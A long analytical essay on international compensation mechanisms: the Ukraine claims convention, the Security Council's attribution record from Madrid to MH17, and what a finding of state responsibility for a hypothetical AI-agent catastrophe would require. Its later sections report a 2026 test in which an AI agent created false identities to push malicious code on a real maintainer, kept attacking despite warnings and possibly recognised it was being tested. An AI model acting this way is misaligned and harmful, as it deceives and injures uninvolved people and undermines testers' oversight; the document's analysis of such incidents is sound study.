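Thirty-four states and the European Union signed the convention on the first day, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2025). ZMINA reports that by 1 October 2026, 40 states and the European Union had signed, but only nine states and the European Union had ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* dates Estonia's ratification to 30 April.

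The convention needs 25 ratifications, so it was 15 short at that count. Mykola Tochytskyi, Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, said that about ten more countries planned to ratify soon, and blamed the delay on parliamentary procedures and elections. Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, reported in *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України* that Germany's parliament approved the convention in October. A country counts towards the 25 only after its government deposits its ratification.

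The ratifying signatories' 2025 contributions to the register must also total at least €3,692,150, half of its budget. That is a small sum, but it prevents 25 of the smallest signatories from bringing the convention into force without some of the larger ones.

The convention can enter into force no sooner than three months after both conditions are met. It was therefore not in force in early December 2026. Even if the missing ratifications all arrived that month, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

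Panels may take even longer. The assembly has up to a year to hold its first meeting. Its decisions to take over the register and to allow the appointment of panels need a two-thirds majority that includes all the members that pay the highest share of the budget, so any one of those states can delay the start of work on claims. A Dutch-chaired preparatory committee has existed since February 2026, according to h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026), and the plan is for the commission to sit in The Hague.

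### Arguments over the Ukraine commission

The convention has broad support among European governments and parliaments. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly backed it unanimously in October 2025, with 84 votes, according to the law firm Avellum's briefing *An important step toward establishing an international compensation commission for Ukraine*. European Pravda's *Committee of Ministers of Council of Europe approves creation of International Claims* (2025) reports that the organisation's governments approved the text three weeks later, and that Ukraine's foreign minister called it the "long-awaited" second element of the compensation mechanism and urged all partners to join.

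The commission has good practical reasons to start before Russia agrees to anything. Witnesses move away, and owners repair or demolish damaged buildings, so a claimant who waits for a peace treaty may have little evidence left. A body of reasoned awards would also give Ukraine a specific sum to negotiate over. If Russia later joined, or a government released frozen assets, the commission could pay people without first spending years reviewing their claims.

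Russia rejects the whole project. In the German parliament, the far-right Alternative for Germany voted against the convention, while the conservatives, Social Democrats, Greens and Left supported it. Russia's complaint that a group of states has appointed itself to judge another has some merit, because states must accept Russia's responsibility to become members. This matters little for the invasion itself, which 141 states deplored and whose main facts are public. But a finding by such a body, in Russia's absence, on an event like the collapse of the Kakhovka dam would convince far fewer people.

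Tochytskyi said that the number of claims understated the real damage and that trust in the mechanism would not grow until people saw a first payment. A peace deal that waived claims could also leave the commission with awards that Ukraine had promised not to pursue. A US plan that became public in November 2025 would have had the parties drop their claims over the war.

Tochytskyi's point about payment seems the most serious of these. Panels can decide claims without jurisdiction over Russia, but hundreds of thousands of people may receive awards and no money. The wall register shows how long claims can go unresolved when a finding exists but nobody is willing to act on it.

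### The routes compared

| Basis for the claims | Who made the finding | Whom it bound | What remained to be decided | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 687 (1991) | The Security Council | Iraq and all other UN members | Whether each loss was direct, and its amount | Iraq, from its oil income |
| Versailles and the German-American agreements (1919–1922) | Germany and the victors, by treaty | The states that joined each treaty | Which losses counted and their amount, and who had carried out the sabotage | Germany, partly and very late |
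| Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission (2000–2009) | Five arbitrators, after hearing both sides | Eritrea and Ethiopia | Causation and amount, in a second stage before the same arbitrators | No record of payment |
| Register for Israel's wall (2004–2006) | The International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion | Nobody formally | Causation and amount for every claim, with no body to award compensation | Nobody |
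| Ukraine convention (2025) | States that join the convention, after the General Assembly's recommendation | Its members once it enters into force, but not Russia unless it joins | Violations other than the aggression, causation and amount | Nobody yet; the members expect Russia to pay |

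## The Council's record when the responsible party is disputed

The invaders of Kuwait in 1990 and Ukraine in 2022 were known, but the Council has a poor record when an attack's perpetrators hide or the accused government denies involvement. The Council once named the wrong group within hours of a bombing. Later, Russian vetoes shut down investigators the Council had appointed in Syria and blocked a tribunal on the destruction of a passenger aircraft over Ukraine. Libya eventually paid for the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, but it paid under a settlement, and the Council had never found it liable.

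### The wrong name in Resolution 1530

On the morning of 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. About eleven hours later, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1530, which condemned the attacks as "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA", the Basque separatist organisation. The meeting in New York lasted five minutes, from 12:35 p.m. to 12:40 p.m., according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Madrid Terrorist Bombings* (2004).

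The Council had no evidence of its own. Spain was then an elected member, and its foreign minister, Ana Palacio, lobbied hard for the resolution to mention ETA, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Other members had misgivings but gave in. The Council had not blamed any group in its resolutions on the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Bali bombings. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, said he had supported the text because "we have no evidence to the contrary". His reasoning reversed the usual burden of proof, and nobody in New York could have gathered contrary evidence in a few hours.

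It was reasonable at first to suspect ETA, which had killed more than 800 people since the 1960s. Spanish police had stopped it from bombing a train less than three months earlier. But that evening, after the Council voted, Spain's interior minister announced that police had found detonators and a tape of Koranic verses in a van near one of the stations. The government also had a political interest in blaming ETA. It faced an election in three days and had sent troops to Iraq, so an Islamist attack was likely to hurt it more with voters than an attack by ETA.

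The government lost the election. The next day, 15 March, Spain's ambassador wrote to the Council that his government had been "firmly convinced" of ETA's guilt because of the immediate background, the information it had and its experts' analysis. In the letter, which Scoop's *Spain Explains ETA Reference After Madrid Attack* quotes, he added that new evidence pointed to citizens of other countries. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, whose own statement had not mentioned ETA, said there was a lesson for everybody, "including the council members".

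In 2007 a Spanish court convicted 21 people over the 2004 Madrid train bombings, most of them members or associates of an Islamist cell, and found no evidence that ETA had taken part. It set compensation for the victims at between €30,000 and €1.5 million each, and Spain also paid victims under its own law on terrorism. Neither the convictions nor the compensation was based on Resolution 1530, in which the Council had attributed the bombings to ETA. The Council never corrected the resolution.

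In *Naming and Shaming*, O'Donnell (2006) asks how far a state can manipulate the Council and whether the Council needs evidence before it says who was responsible. O'Donnell thinks only the rhetoric of the war on terror can explain the Council's haste in blaming ETA, but Spain's seat on the Council probably contributed too. Other members had little reason to challenge Spain while it was grieving, and none of them wanted to defend ETA. The veto protects an accused party only if it has an ally among the permanent members.

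The mistake did little damage because the Council attached no sanctions or compensation to it. The mistake would have been much more serious if the Council had also created a claims body. Panels bound by the Council's resolutions, as the panels on Iraq were, would have had to treat ETA's responsibility as settled, even while Spanish police were arresting other people. Only the Council could have corrected the finding, and any permanent member could have blocked the correction.

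### Libya and the Lockerbie bombing

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. Investigators traced clothes from the suitcase that had held the bomb to a shop in Malta, and matched a fragment of circuit board to timers that a Swiss firm had supplied to Libya. In November 1991 Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah, whom they described as intelligence agents.

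The British and US governments then told Libya to hand over both men, disclose what it knew, accept responsibility for the actions of its officials and pay appropriate compensation. In Resolution 731 of January 1992, the Council unanimously urged Libya to respond fully to these requests and to a French request about the 1989 bombing of another airliner. All three governments voted, although Libya argued that they were parties to a dispute and so had to abstain.

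Libya denied any involvement and offered to deal with the suspects itself. It relied on the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, under which a state can either extradite a suspect or pass the case to its own prosecutors. On 31 March 1992 the Council adopted Resolution 748 under Chapter VII by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution ordered Libya to comply with the requests and banned flights and arms sales to the country. Libya had already asked the International Court of Justice to protect its rights under the Montreal Convention. The Court declined to order interim protection because Libya had to carry out the Council's decision in the meantime.

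The Council did not find in either resolution that Libya had bombed the aircraft. In Resolution 748, it identified the threat to peace as Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions and to respond fully to the requests. This wording let the Council avoid deciding who had planted the bomb. But a government that says it is innocent cannot fully meet a demand to accept responsibility, so the Council was in effect pressing Libya to pay for a crime before any court had tried the suspects.

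After holding out for seven years, Libya surrendered both men in April 1999 for trial by Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands, and the Council suspended the sanctions. In January 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. They also inferred that the plot was "of Libyan origin". No court came closer to a finding against the state, but Libya was not a defendant and the judges had no power to order it to pay.

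After negotiations, Libya wrote in an August 2003 letter to the Council that it "accepts responsibility for the actions of its officials". Under the ordinary rules of attribution, that was enough to support a duty to pay. Libya did not have to admit that it had ordered the Lockerbie bombing, or even that Megrahi had carried it out. In 2004 its prime minister told the BBC that the country had paid to buy peace, but the government disowned the remark after the United States objected.

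Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim, or $2.7 billion in all. The families would receive $4 million per victim when the UN sanctions ended, $4 million when the United States lifted its own sanctions, and $2 million when it removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Damages for a death do not normally depend on a change in sanctions policy, so the schedule makes more sense as payment for Libya's return to normal relations. The Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, with France and the United States abstaining, and the parties withdrew the case from the International Court of Justice. The families received the last instalment in 2008, after a wider settlement between Libya and the United States.

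Some people still doubt Megrahi's conviction. He maintained his innocence until his death in 2012, and a Scottish review body twice referred the case to the appeal court, which upheld the verdict in 2021. The settlement did not depend on the verdict, so a different ruling would not have undone it.

Lockerbie is the best evidence that the Council can get compensation from a state that has not lost a war. Even so, the compensation took more than eleven years from the first sanctions, even though no permanent member was willing to use its veto for Libya. The 270 families could also negotiate through lawyers for a standard sum per death, so nobody had to value hundreds of thousands of different losses.

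### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons, yet attacks with chlorine and other chemicals continued.

The Council then tried to separate identifying the responsible party from deciding what to do next. In Resolution 2235 of August 2015, it created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks "to the greatest extent feasible". The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The vote was unanimous and so included Russia, the Syrian government's main ally on the Council.

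The investigators blamed both the Syrian government and the armed group Islamic State for chemical attacks. In their first year they examined nine attacks. By October 2016 they had concluded that government forces had used chlorine in three of them and that Islamic State had used mustard gas in a fourth. In October 2017 they blamed Islamic State for another mustard gas attack, and the government for the sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April that year.

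The evidence on Khan Shaykhun was strong but incomplete. The investigators concluded that a bomb dropped by an aircraft had made the crater. The sarin contained the same chemical markers as Syria's old stockpile, and samples supplied by the Syrian government also tested positive for sarin. But the investigators did not visit the town because they considered it too dangerous, and they took no samples at the airbase from which Syria's accusers said the aircraft had flown. Russia concentrated on these gaps. It was fair to want a further inquiry because of them, but they were a weak reason to abolish the only body that could have conducted one.

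In February 2017, Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions based on the earlier findings. On 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. It vetoed two more drafts in November, one of which would have extended the mandate by only thirty days, and the mandate expired. The investigators took less than seven months to identify who was responsible for Khan Shaykhun, but the Council imposed no sanctions and ordered no compensation.

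Other states then moved the work outside the Council. In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted by 82 to 24 to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons identify perpetrators in Syria. Russia argued that only the Council could grant such a power. The organisation's new team has since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one in Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. The team looks for reasonable grounds to believe that a party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use.

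In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation, a mild penalty that did not help the victims. No international body has awarded them compensation. President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, but the Syrian state remains liable for what its forces did. If a claims body were created, it could rely on the team's reports.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Four days later the Council adopted Resolution 2166, with Russia's support, calling for a full and independent international investigation.

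A year later Malaysia proposed that the Council create a criminal tribunal under Chapter VII. Eleven members voted for the draft on 29 July 2015, and Angola, China and Venezuela abstained. Russia vetoed it, arguing that a tribunal was premature and that the investigation had been neither independent nor transparent. The first objection had some force because the inquiry was unfinished, but when Russia cast its veto, investigators already suspected that a Russian weapon had been used.

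The Netherlands, which lost 196 citizens on Flight MH17, led a joint criminal investigation with Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. In 2016, AP reported, the team concluded that a Buk, a mobile air-defence system, had come from Russia and had fired on the plane from separatist-held territory. In May 2018 the team traced the launcher to a Russian army unit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*.

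In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence to life imprisonment for downing Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, and awarded compensation to victims' relatives. The court also found that Russia had controlled the separatists' self-declared republic in Donetsk since at least May 2014, as Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014* reports. Russia has refused to extradite the convicted Russians. Many families had settled with Malaysia Airlines in 2016, since an airline owes compensation for passengers' deaths regardless of who fired the missile.

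### The aviation council's finding

Australia and the Netherlands needed a body that had jurisdiction over Russia and gave it no veto, and they found one in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. Its governing body, the ICAO Council, has 36 member states and can decide disputes about the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. A state that is party to a dispute may not vote on it. Article 3 bis of the treaty forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members added it after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

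The two governments filed their complaint in March 2022. A year later the ICAO Council decided that it could hear the case. Wong and Dreyfus (2023) announced the decision for the Australian government in *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 Legal Proceedings*. Russia took part until June 2024, then withdrew, saying it did not recognise the organisation's jurisdiction (Meduza, *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing*, 2025).

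On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council voted by a large majority that Russia had broken Article 3 bis. According to ICAO, this was the first time its Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. The vote came almost eleven years after the crash because the criminal investigation took years, Russia contested jurisdiction, and the applicants did not file until nearly four years after they had publicly held Russia responsible.

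The ICAO Council resembles the Security Council more than a court, because its members are governments. But it received written submissions and held hearings over several sessions before it voted, while the Security Council spent five minutes on the Madrid bombings. This suggests that a political body can make a credible finding about a disputed event if it hears both sides and no member has a veto. Russia would disagree, since its foreign ministry calls ICAO politically biased and under Western control.

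Two months later the European Court of Human Rights unanimously reached the same conclusion in the wider judgment on Ukraine, which deferred compensation. The court did not need to decide exactly who had fired the missile, since Russia was answerable for both its own soldiers and the separatists. It also held Russia responsible for adding to the relatives' suffering through its denials and its obstruction of the investigation.

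### The appeal and reparation

In its written decision of 30 June 2025, the ICAO Council ordered the three states to begin good-faith negotiations immediately on "full reparation", in the words of the Government of the Netherlands' *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council 17 July 2025* (2025). It did not set a sum. The headline of Dougherty (2025), *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack*, therefore goes too far, because Russia only had to negotiate reparation and the talks could have failed.

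On 18 September 2025 Russia appealed the ICAO Council's decision to the International Court of Justice. It mainly argues that the Council had no jurisdiction because the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the conduct to Russia and the scope of the Council's powers. The main argument is awkward for Russia, which denies any involvement in the downing, but if the Court accepts it, the judges could annul the decision without deciding who destroyed the aircraft.

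There is little precedent. According to Foysal's *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, the Court has received five cases about ICAO Council decisions and had decided three of them before the MH17 case. All three concerned jurisdiction, and each time the Court upheld the ICAO Council's right to hear the dispute. That record is encouraging for Australia and the Netherlands, but none of those cases involved a missile or a war.

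In November 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that it had challenged the decision on nine grounds, that the case had reached the merits, and that the appeal had frozen the decision, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The ministry is probably right about the freeze, because Article 86 of the Chicago Convention suspends decisions of this kind until the Court has ruled. Russia therefore has no enforceable duty to negotiate under the decision for now.

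Russia has paid no reparation for the MH17 disaster. By late November 2026 the disaster had cost the Dutch government more than €220 million, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026), and the government had not recovered the money. The victims' families cannot claim through the Ukraine commission, because its mandate covers only events from 2022 onward.

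### Why Kuwait was easier

| Event | When a body first correctly identified who was responsible | Who resisted | Compensation from the responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | The Council, the same day | Nobody disputed whose army it was | $52.4 billion |
| Madrid bombings, 2004 | A Spanish court, after more than three years | Nobody opposed the Council's wrong answer | Ordered by the court, but public funds paid victims |
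| Lockerbie bombing, 1988 | A Scottish court, after twelve years | Libya | Up to $2.7 billion, by settlement |
| Khan Shaykhun attack, 2017 | Investigators, after nearly seven months | Syria and Russia | None |
| Flight MH17, 2014 | The ICAO Council, as regards Russia's responsibility, after nearly eleven years | Russia | None |

In Kuwait the Council could rely on events that hundreds of thousands of people had seen. In the other cases investigators had to reconstruct what happened from bomb fragments, soil samples or a missile's route, and the suspect often controlled part of the evidence. Governments had to choose between taking time to establish the facts and acting quickly on an interested party's account.

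Voting made this worse in both cases. The members accepted Spain's account too easily because none of them had a reason to oppose it, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the Council has named the right party. In the Syrian case, Russia rejected a detailed finding against its ally, so a veto does little to show that investigators have named the wrong one.

Compensation has also depended much less on identifying the responsible party than the Kuwait precedent suggests. Investigators quickly named those responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack, but the victims received nothing. Libya paid to end the sanctions, without admitting that it had bombed the aircraft. When a respondent has denied the facts, compensation has depended at least as much on pressure as on proof.

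All these disputes were still simple in that each accusation concerned a single state or armed group, even though the investigators in Syria blamed different parties for different attacks. The competing accusations also excluded each other, so if an Islamist cell had bombed the trains in Madrid, ETA had not.

MH17 came closest to a case of shared responsibility. Dutch air-safety investigators concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace over the fighting, and Russia complains that the courts ignored Ukraine's role. But the ICAO case was only about the missile, so the ICAO Council never had to divide the loss between the state that supplied the missile and the state that let airliners fly overhead.

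## What a finding of responsibility for an AI catastrophe would require

A finding like the one against Iraq depends on several steps, and any of them could fail after an AI catastrophe. Suppose that one January a group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) shuts down hospital networks and power stations in Poland, Morocco and Kenya. The blackouts last eleven days. Four thousand people die, and two million people and businesses suffer losses.

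The agents got in through software that a Portuguese company uses to maintain equipment remotely for hospitals and grid operators. Some ran on the company's own servers, where its staff had set them to install security updates, and used an American developer's model over the internet. Others used a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran on servers that someone had rented in Singapore under stolen identities. Nobody claims responsibility for the attack. The company's agents may have gone beyond their task, or an outsider may have hijacked them.

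### The system and its operator

Investigators would first have to establish which software did the damage and who was running it. The hospitals and power stations have records of the commands that reached their equipment. The Portuguese company has its instructions to the agents, the American developer may have logs of what its model received and produced, and the firm in Singapore has payment records. The Chinese developer probably has nothing, because a downloaded model can run without any contact with its maker. The evidence is spread over at least six countries, and much of it belongs to companies that could be found liable if it were disclosed.

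Even a cooperative developer can overlook evidence in its own files. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the leading American developer Anthropic, describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July 2026 but had missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

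The style of an attack may not identify the developer either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Six of the models, including models from both companies, sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the challenge.

### The July 2026 test

Järviniemi and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within a government department. They investigated an incident in AISI's own tests that caused no known harm but shows how hard it can be to determine what part a developer played in an event.

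According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. In a larger attack, such reuse would make it harder to tell which agent had done what.

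The model, its developer and the tester all contributed. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, and nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. It had no live monitoring designed for the test and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden part of the network in seven of ten runs with this mistake. AISI accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but pointed out that an agent had also misbehaved in some runs where the task was solvable as intended.

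AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as out of bounds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the company called the worst run "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately if they had been on.

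Both organisations reran the incident with simulated internet access and changed what the model knew. In Anthropic's replays starting from early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 13 per cent when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the record showed that the developers were real.

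AISI started its replays at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. When they included all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person.

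These results are fairly consistent. A warning at the start seems to help much more than one given halfway through, which suggests that the tester's instructions matter. The model's persistence after clear warnings suggests that its training also played a part, but neither result shows how to divide the blame.

Anthropic suggests that improved training may help explain why its newer models behaved better. But AISI could not rule out that these models had recognised they were being tested, since this possibility came up much more often in their reasoning. If they had, a developer could cite good test results as proof of reasonable care even if its model was still dangerous in ordinary use.

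Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion helps finish the task. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about the training. Anthropic has that information. The two sides had agreed that a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR for an independent review.

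Such cooperation can stop. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had, for the first time, left AISI out of its tests before releasing a newer model. After a catastrophe with thousands of deaths, a developer's lawyers would probably be much more cautious about sharing transcripts than Anthropic was after an incident that harmed nobody.

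### Connecting a company to a state

Suppose investigators do work out what happened in the hypothetical case. The companies involved are private, so a finding against a state would need a link between the state and the harmful conduct. Four of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles could provide that link.

| Article | Conduct that counts as the state's | Evidence needed in the invented case | Who has it |
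|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of a state organ | That a government agency ran or hijacked the agents | The agency, the server firms and perhaps foreign intelligence services |
| 5 | Acts of a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A law giving the company such a power, and proof that it was using it | Governments, in records that are often public |
| 8 | Acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control | Orders to the company, or control of the operation | The government and the company |
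| 11 | Acts that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A clear decision to take over the conduct | Usually the public record |

In the July 2026 test, AISI's decisions to leave internet access on and the filters off were acts of the British state under Article 4, because AISI is part of a government department. Under Article 7, a state is also responsible when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. It is unclear whether this rule covers an AI agent that goes beyond its task, and no international court appears to have ruled on the question. The safer approach is to treat the agent as a tool and ask what the officials did with it.

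In the invented case, the conduct probably can't be attributed to a state under Article 5. A typical case that the article covers is a private security firm that guards a prison under contract, because it uses powers of detention that normally belong to the state. Maintaining equipment, even in public hospitals, and training an AI model are both ordinary commercial services.

Article 8 looks more promising, since governments fund AI developers and buy from them, but the courts have set a demanding test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A defence contract with the American developer would therefore prove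 very little. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, but that general duty does not show that an official directed this attack.

Under the rule in Article 11, the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran became an act of Iran when Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and announced that it would continue. The Court treated the militants as agents of the state from then on. A government that merely defended its national AI company after a catastrophe would not be adopting the company's conduct as its own. A government would also have no obvious reason to adopt a blackout that killed thousands of people, unless it had wanted the blackout to happen.

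### A failure to prevent the harm

If none of these links exists, a state may still be responsible for its own failure to exercise due diligence. The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is a closer parallel than the Corfu Channel case. The Court advised that a state can commit a wrong by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, although the emissions are not the state's act.

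In the hypothetical catastrophe, a claimant would have to show that the United States, China or Portugal knew or should have known of the danger, could have reduced it and failed to take reasonable measures. The best evidence would be the warnings, inspection reports and internal advice to ministers in the accused government's files.

Foreseeability has become much easier to prove since the summer of 2026, because a government could now hardly claim that nobody had imagined an AI agent attacking outsiders. In its report, AISI admitted that it had not anticipated agents turning their internet access against real people and had not reviewed the risk quickly enough as models improved. Järviniemi and colleagues list other incidents in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Google acted against real targets. The Record reported that such disclosures had raised questions about liability and how well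 the industry contains its systems.

It is much less clear what a government should have done with the warning. AISI responded by tightening network controls, monitoring its tests live and checking that tasks could be solved as intended. These are sensible measures for a laboratory, but no treaty requires governments to impose them on every company that runs agents, and a court would have to decide how much regulation was enough.

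### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is. They start from the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against a serious and possibly irreversible harm. They regard this as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them.

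If this is right, a government could not excuse its inaction by pointing to disagreement among scientists. That would help claimants, because there will nearly always be some disagreement before a catastrophe.

But both foundations are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and the United States has argued in trade disputes that precaution is an approach and not a binding rule. The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China has signed but not ratified it, and the United States has ratified it but maintains that it protects only people on American territory. The UN committee that monitors the treaty holds that a state must also consider foreseeable effects on lives abroad. The victims in Poland, Morocco and Kenya would need the committee's view to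 prevail.

The argument also concerns extinction, so a claimant would have to show that the duty covers smaller catastrophes too, such as a blackout that kills 4,000 people. This is probably the easiest gap to close, since states' duty to protect life is not limited to threats to everyone.

Breach is harder to establish, because a duty to regulate does not determine which rules a state must adopt, or whether a law on testing and incident reporting would satisfy it. Druzin and colleagues find that existing regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, does not directly confront the risk of extinction. If failing to confront that risk directly is enough for a breach, nearly every government has committed one, including those of the three countries that lost power. A claimant could reply that due diligence depends on a state's capacity, so the United States and China owe more than Kenya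 does. That seems reasonable, but it does not show what regulation would be adequate.

Even a proven breach might not lead to compensation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It ordered no payment for that violation, because nobody had shown that meeting the duty would have averted the genocide. In the invented case, stricter American rules might have stopped the Portuguese company's agents but made no difference to the downloaded Chinese model in Singapore.

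Claimants would have one advantage over Bosnia because investigators can rerun an AI system under different conditions. Anthropic's replays, in which one change cut the attack rate from 83 to 13 per cent, are a rough example of evidence about what might have happened otherwise. But the replays used simulated internet responses, and the company warned that they might not match the original conditions. Running such tests also requires the developer's cooperation unless the model's weights are public.

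### A threat to the peace

Once the facts were established, finding a threat to the peace would be the easiest step. If an Ebola outbreak could qualify, a blackout that crosses borders and kills thousands surely could too. The evidence would be hospital records and grid operators' reports, which the affected governments would be eager to supply.

The Council could then call for emergency aid and order all states to preserve the relevant servers and logs. It could do both without finding anyone responsible, and its members might well prefer to stop there, which would leave a claims body without a respondent.

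### The veto

Stauffacher (2026) writes in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that only a handful of actors, concentrated in the United States, China and Europe, have everything needed to develop the most advanced models. The United States and China are permanent members of the Council, as are the two European countries best known for AI development, Britain and France. The state most responsible for an AI catastrophe would therefore probably have a veto, which Iraq did not have in 1991.

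In the invented case, neither the United States nor China would have to abstain from a vote under Chapter VII. The United States could veto a draft that blamed it for failing to regulate the American developer, and China could veto one that blamed it over the downloaded model. Both would have a reason to vote against a draft that blamed them both.

Even a draft that blamed only a company might fail, because a government may want to protect an industry it considers strategic or avoid a precedent that another country could use against it later. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, which makes a veto more embarrassing but does not override it.

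The veto could also distort a finding that did pass. The permanent members would find it easiest to blame the Portuguese company that ran some of the agents, or Portugal for failing to supervise it, because Portugal has no veto. The company may deserve part of the blame, but a resolution that named only the company or Portugal would bind a claims body to an incomplete account, and the developers' home states could block any correction.

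If the July 2026 test had ended in a disaster, claimants would have been even worse off. The tester was part of the British state and both developers are American, so every state with an obvious connection to the event could have vetoed a finding against itself.

### Declaring a company liable

The Council could try to avoid the problem of attribution by declaring an AI developer liable directly, but it appears never to have declared a company liable to pay compensation. In the proceedings over Kuwait, companies were claimants, and Iraq was the only respondent.

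The Council has acted against companies in other ways. Its sanctions committees have frozen the assets of firms accused of supporting North Korea's weapons programmes or armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2002 a panel of experts appointed at the Council's request named 85 businesses in Congo that it considered in breach of OECD guidelines on corporate conduct. An inquiry the Council endorsed in 2004 later found that more than 2,200 companies had made illicit payments to Iraq under the UN's oil-for-food programme. The Council did not order any of these companies to pay compensation.

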